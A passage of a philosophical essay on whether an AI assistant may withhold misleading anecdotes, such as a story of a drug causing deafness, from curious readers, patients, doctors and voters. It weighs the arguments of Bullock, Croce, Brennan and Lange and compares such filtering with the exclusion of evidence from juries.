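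On the second condition, Bullock argues that the other reasons are never neutral when a competent adult is the one meant to benefit. Interfering with her inquiry overrides her say over her own affairs, which is always some reason against it. The filter otherwise seems to meet this condition more easily, since the patient's health gives the assistant a further reason to stop her from rejecting a good drug out of fear, and in the curious reader's case the other reasons look neutral. Bullock concludes that we have to weigh the reasons rather than just check that they all favor interfering, but doesn't conclude that all such interference is wrong.

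Bullock shows why with the case of Daphne, who took a genetic test, then became pregnant and decided she didn't want the result. Daphne has been preparing for the possibility that her child will have a fatal disease, but her doctor knows there is no risk. Telling her would go against her wishes, so the reasons aren't aligned. Even so, Bullock thinks it would probably be right to tell her, because it would end a great deal of pointless worry.

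If the filter did satisfy Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions, that would be enough to justify it without comparing it to courtroom practice. The conditions would also require its designer to produce evidence about users, which the comparison with judges had seemed to make unnecessary.

### Why improve the reader's beliefs?

Bullock's dilemma about the value of better beliefs is a problem for the filter whichever answer the designer gives. If he says that better beliefs matter because they help people live well, he is committed to making people's beliefs worse whenever that would help them more. Bullock points out that telling patients about a drug's side effects can cause those effects. An assistant designed only to promote a patient's wellbeing might therefore hide an accurate list of common side effects as well as the violinist's story. The patient might feel better as a result, but nobody could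 claim that the information was hidden to improve her beliefs.

Alternatively, the designer might say that true beliefs are valuable whether or not they improve the reader's life. He then has to explain why that value outweighs her say over her own affairs. Bullock imagines that someone plays you physics lectures while you sleep, and you wake up knowing some quantum mechanics. The subject doesn't interest you, and knowing it doesn't affect your wellbeing. Bullock thinks you could rightly complain, even if you had wanted to learn quantum mechanics. The curious reader has a similar complaint against the filter, and unlike the sleeper, she was awake and had asked for what it withheld.

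Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, tries to show that some interference escapes this dilemma. He proposes that improving someone's beliefs can outweigh her say in the matter if it also makes her more autonomous, meaning better able to make rational choices and run her own life. In his example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believed conspiracy theories about the CIA. She moves to the city and asks her new friend Mary not to talk about the subject. Mary invites her to dinner anyway and shows her the evidence against the theories, along with articles on how closed communities sustain such beliefs. Croce thinks Mary is justified even if Sarah ends up less happy, because Sarah can now decide for herself how to live. Learning physics doesn't make the sleeper more autonomous in this way, so playing him the lectures is still wrong.

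Croce's answer does little to justify the filter, because Mary gives Sarah information, whereas the assistant removes it. He describes communities like Sarah's as ones that keep their members from hearing relevant information, so the assistant seems more like the village than like Mary. The designer could reply that removing a frightening story increases the patient's autonomy, because such a story can make her less able to choose rationally. That may be true of this one decision, but she will hear the next frightening story from a friend or a newspaper, and she will have learned nothing from the filter about how to judge it.

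Withholding information can sometimes pass Croce's test. In another of his examples, a professor doesn't tell a gifted student the answer to a problem because the student will become a better mathematician by working on it. The same reasoning supports an assistant that makes a student do her own algebra, but not one that hides the violinist story, since the reader can't practise on a story she doesn't know exists.

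### Users who decide for others

The argument about stakes would fail if everyone's beliefs affected other people as much as a juror's do. The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford held that no one's belief is a purely private matter. Other people do have some stake in what the curious reader believes, because the reader may tell a friend with migraines that the drug makes people go deaf, and the friend may throw away her tablets.

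But if such a small stake justified withholding evidence, almost any evidence could be withheld. Courts don't reason this way even about jurors, who are free to read about the old conviction after the trial and tell their friends. Clifford's point also counts against filtering, because the reader might also have passed on the warning about aspirin. People whose decisions regularly affect others are a more useful comparison.

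| Who forms the belief | Who mainly bears the cost of a mistake | How much does one person's belief decide? | Can those affected refuse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror | The defendant | Often a great deal | No |
| Doctor | Her patients | A great deal | Usually |
| Employer | Job applicants | A great deal | No, though they can apply elsewhere |
| Voter | Everyone the government rules | Almost nothing | No |
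| Curious reader | Hardly anyone | Nothing | The question doesn't arise |

Employers are in a fairly similar position to jurors. Croce describes two colleagues, Jerry and Kate, drawing up a shortlist of job applicants. Kate knows that Jerry is biased against women, so she gives him CVs without names or personal details. Croce discusses whether she may do this for the sake of Jerry's own judgment, but adds in a note that she may well be entitled to do it to protect the applicants, who have a right to a fair assessment. The same right could justify an assistant in hiding applicants' sex from a recruiter. This wouldn't need to be paternalism, just as a judge's exclusion of an old conviction wouldn't.

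Voters are a harder case. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, compares them with jurors. He describes one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that no defendant should have to submit to any of them, because it is unjust for incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions to take away people's liberty or property by force. Elections also impose serious decisions on people by force, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

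One voter's belief decides very little, which weakens any argument from Brennan's view that an assistant should keep misleading political stories from voters just as a judge keeps old convictions from jurors. The legal scholar Somin points out that a juror's vote is likely to be decisive in a trial, while a voter has only an infinitesimal chance of affecting an election. Brennan replies to this kind of objection that a vote is still a share of political power, even if it changes nothing. That may be a good reason to care about who votes, but it is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a particular voter, because the benefit to everyone else is so small.

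A designer could answer that a filter might well change an election because it affects millions of votes at once, but that makes the filter more dangerous as well as more useful. Brennan asks why any fellow citizen should have even a tiny share of power over him, and whoever controlled what millions of voters read would have far more than that. He also accepts the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better doesn't give someone authority over others, just as a nutritionist who knows which diet would be good for you has no right to make you follow it.

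Brennan's own remedy is to restrict the vote, perhaps through an exam, rather than to control what voters learn. His argument also concerns how people decide, not just whether they decide correctly. In one of his examples, a doctor consults a witchdoctor, who throws alphabet soup on a fire and reads the name of a drug in the letters. The doctor has wronged her patient even if the drug is the right one. This example doesn't rule out a filter, which is more reliable than the witchdoctor's method, but it does mean that the designer can't defend the filter to voters merely by showing that they voted for the right candidate.

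The courtroom comparison is strongest for the doctor who asked about the violinist. If the drug spares each of her 300 patients two days of migraine a month, rejecting it because of one story could leave them with up to 600 more days of pain a month between them. The patients didn't choose to bear the effects of her misreading a newspaper, just as defendants don't choose to be misjudged by jurors. So the reason for the filter would be the patients' welfare, which doesn't require paternalism toward the doctor.

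The doctor's situation still differs from a trial in important ways. Her patients can ask for a second opinion or refuse the tablets, whereas a defendant can't decline a verdict. A judge rules on the evidence after hearing from both sides, and the lawyers know what the jury won't hear. If the assistant leaves out the violinist without saying so, neither the doctor nor her patients can object. A hospital could come closer to the court's arrangement by telling its doctors that the assistant leaves single cases out of routine answers on prescribing, and by having a specialist review the omissions.

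Doctors also sometimes need reports of unusual cases. If a drug causes deafness in 1 in 50,000 people, a trial that gives it to 20,000 will probably produce no cases. Doctors may first discover the harm when they compare patients like the violinist. An assistant that hid every such report from every doctor could spare patients needless fear for years, but it could also keep doctors from discovering a real danger.

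### Asking for a filter

Some users would welcome a filter. The doctor might tell the assistant to leave out newspaper stories when she asks about a drug, because she knows that they stay in her mind. Examiners can ask for students' names to be hidden for the same reason. Following the doctor's instruction isn't paternalism, because she has consented. The designer can justify the filter by her consent, and the comparison with jurors adds nothing to that justification, because jurors don't choose which evidence judges keep from them.

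If Ahlstrom-Vij is right about overconfidence, though, the people who would benefit most from a filter are unlikely to ask for one. Making the filter the default would reach them, but it would also weaken their consent. Jackson thinks philosophers should pay more attention to what counts as consent here and what people must consent to. A patient who accepted a company's terms of service without reading them hasn't asked anyone to hide the violinist. She comes much closer to consenting if the assistant explains that it leaves out unrepresentative stories and she tells it to go ahead.

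Suppose she agrees, and a month later she asks for individual reports of hearing loss. This conflicts with her earlier request, but unless she asked the assistant to hold her to that request, the assistant has no good reason to favor it over what she wants now. The assistant can remind her of the earlier request and ask in one sentence whether she has changed her mind, which leaves the choice with her.

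The doctor's consent also doesn't cover her patients. It means the filter isn't paternalistic toward her, but it doesn't settle whether they are better off with a doctor who never hears about unusual cases.

### Adding context

The assistant could also tell users about the violinist and the aspirin, then explain why her story proves so little by giving the trial results and pointing out that a few people suddenly lose their hearing every year whatever they take. Joshi recommends something similar, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls *evidential preemption*. An expert who expects a novice to overrate some evidence tells her in advance that researchers have already taken it into account.

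The assistant could also help by giving the trial results first and the violinist's story second, without withholding anything. Jackson observes that the order in which people receive evidence often affects what they conclude, and that some evidence has to come first. She suggests that choosing the most helpful order may be one of the rare kinds of epistemic paternalism that are clearly acceptable.

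Courts have reason to distrust this approach, because in experiments by Wistrich and colleagues even judges often failed to set aside information they had themselves ruled inadmissible. A reader who fully understands the explanation may still fear the drug more than she should. Whether adding context is better than withholding therefore depends on how much fear remains and what she has to decide. The following figures are invented for two patients, one who would accept an extra risk of deafness of up to 1 in 1,000 and one who would accept only 1 in 5,000.

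| What the patient receives | The extra risk she then believes in | Decision if she accepts up to 1 in 1,000 | Decision if she accepts up to 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial results alone | 1 in 20,000 | Takes the drug | Takes the drug |
| The story alone | 1 in 100 | Refuses | Refuses |
| The story, the trial results and an explanation | 1 in 2,000 | Takes the drug | Refuses |

With the explanation, both patients still overestimate the risk tenfold. This doesn't change the less cautious patient's decision, and she also learns about the aspirin. The more cautious patient turns down a drug she would have taken if she had judged the risk correctly. For her, withholding the story works better than adding context, at least on this decision.

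But an assistant doesn't have to stop after one explanation. It can ask the cautious patient how likely she now thinks deafness is, and then show her that a risk of 1 in 2,000 would have caused about ten extra cases in the trials, which found one. A judge can't question and correct jurors one by one like this. If the patient is still afraid after that, most of the harm falls on her, and she may reasonably prefer that harm to having an assistant that hides things from her.

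Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives a further reason to prefer context. He thinks people should usually defer to AI systems that have proved reliable in a field, but should treat what the systems tell them as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own. They should hold back if, for instance, they have evidence that the system probably didn't consider. The reader whose father has ringing in his ears has such evidence, but she can't recognise its importance if the assistant hides the story about the violinist's aspirin.

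The curious reader should therefore get the story with context, since nobody else needs protection from any mistake she still makes. So should the patient, unless ordinary paternalism gives a strong reason to withhold it. For the doctor, the answer depends on evidence that nobody yet has. If experiments showed that doctors kept rejecting good drugs because of single cases, however well an assistant explained them, their patients' interests could justify leaving such cases out of routine answers. The doctors should still know about the omission and be able to look the cases up, because their patients also need someone to notice when a drug really does cause deafness.
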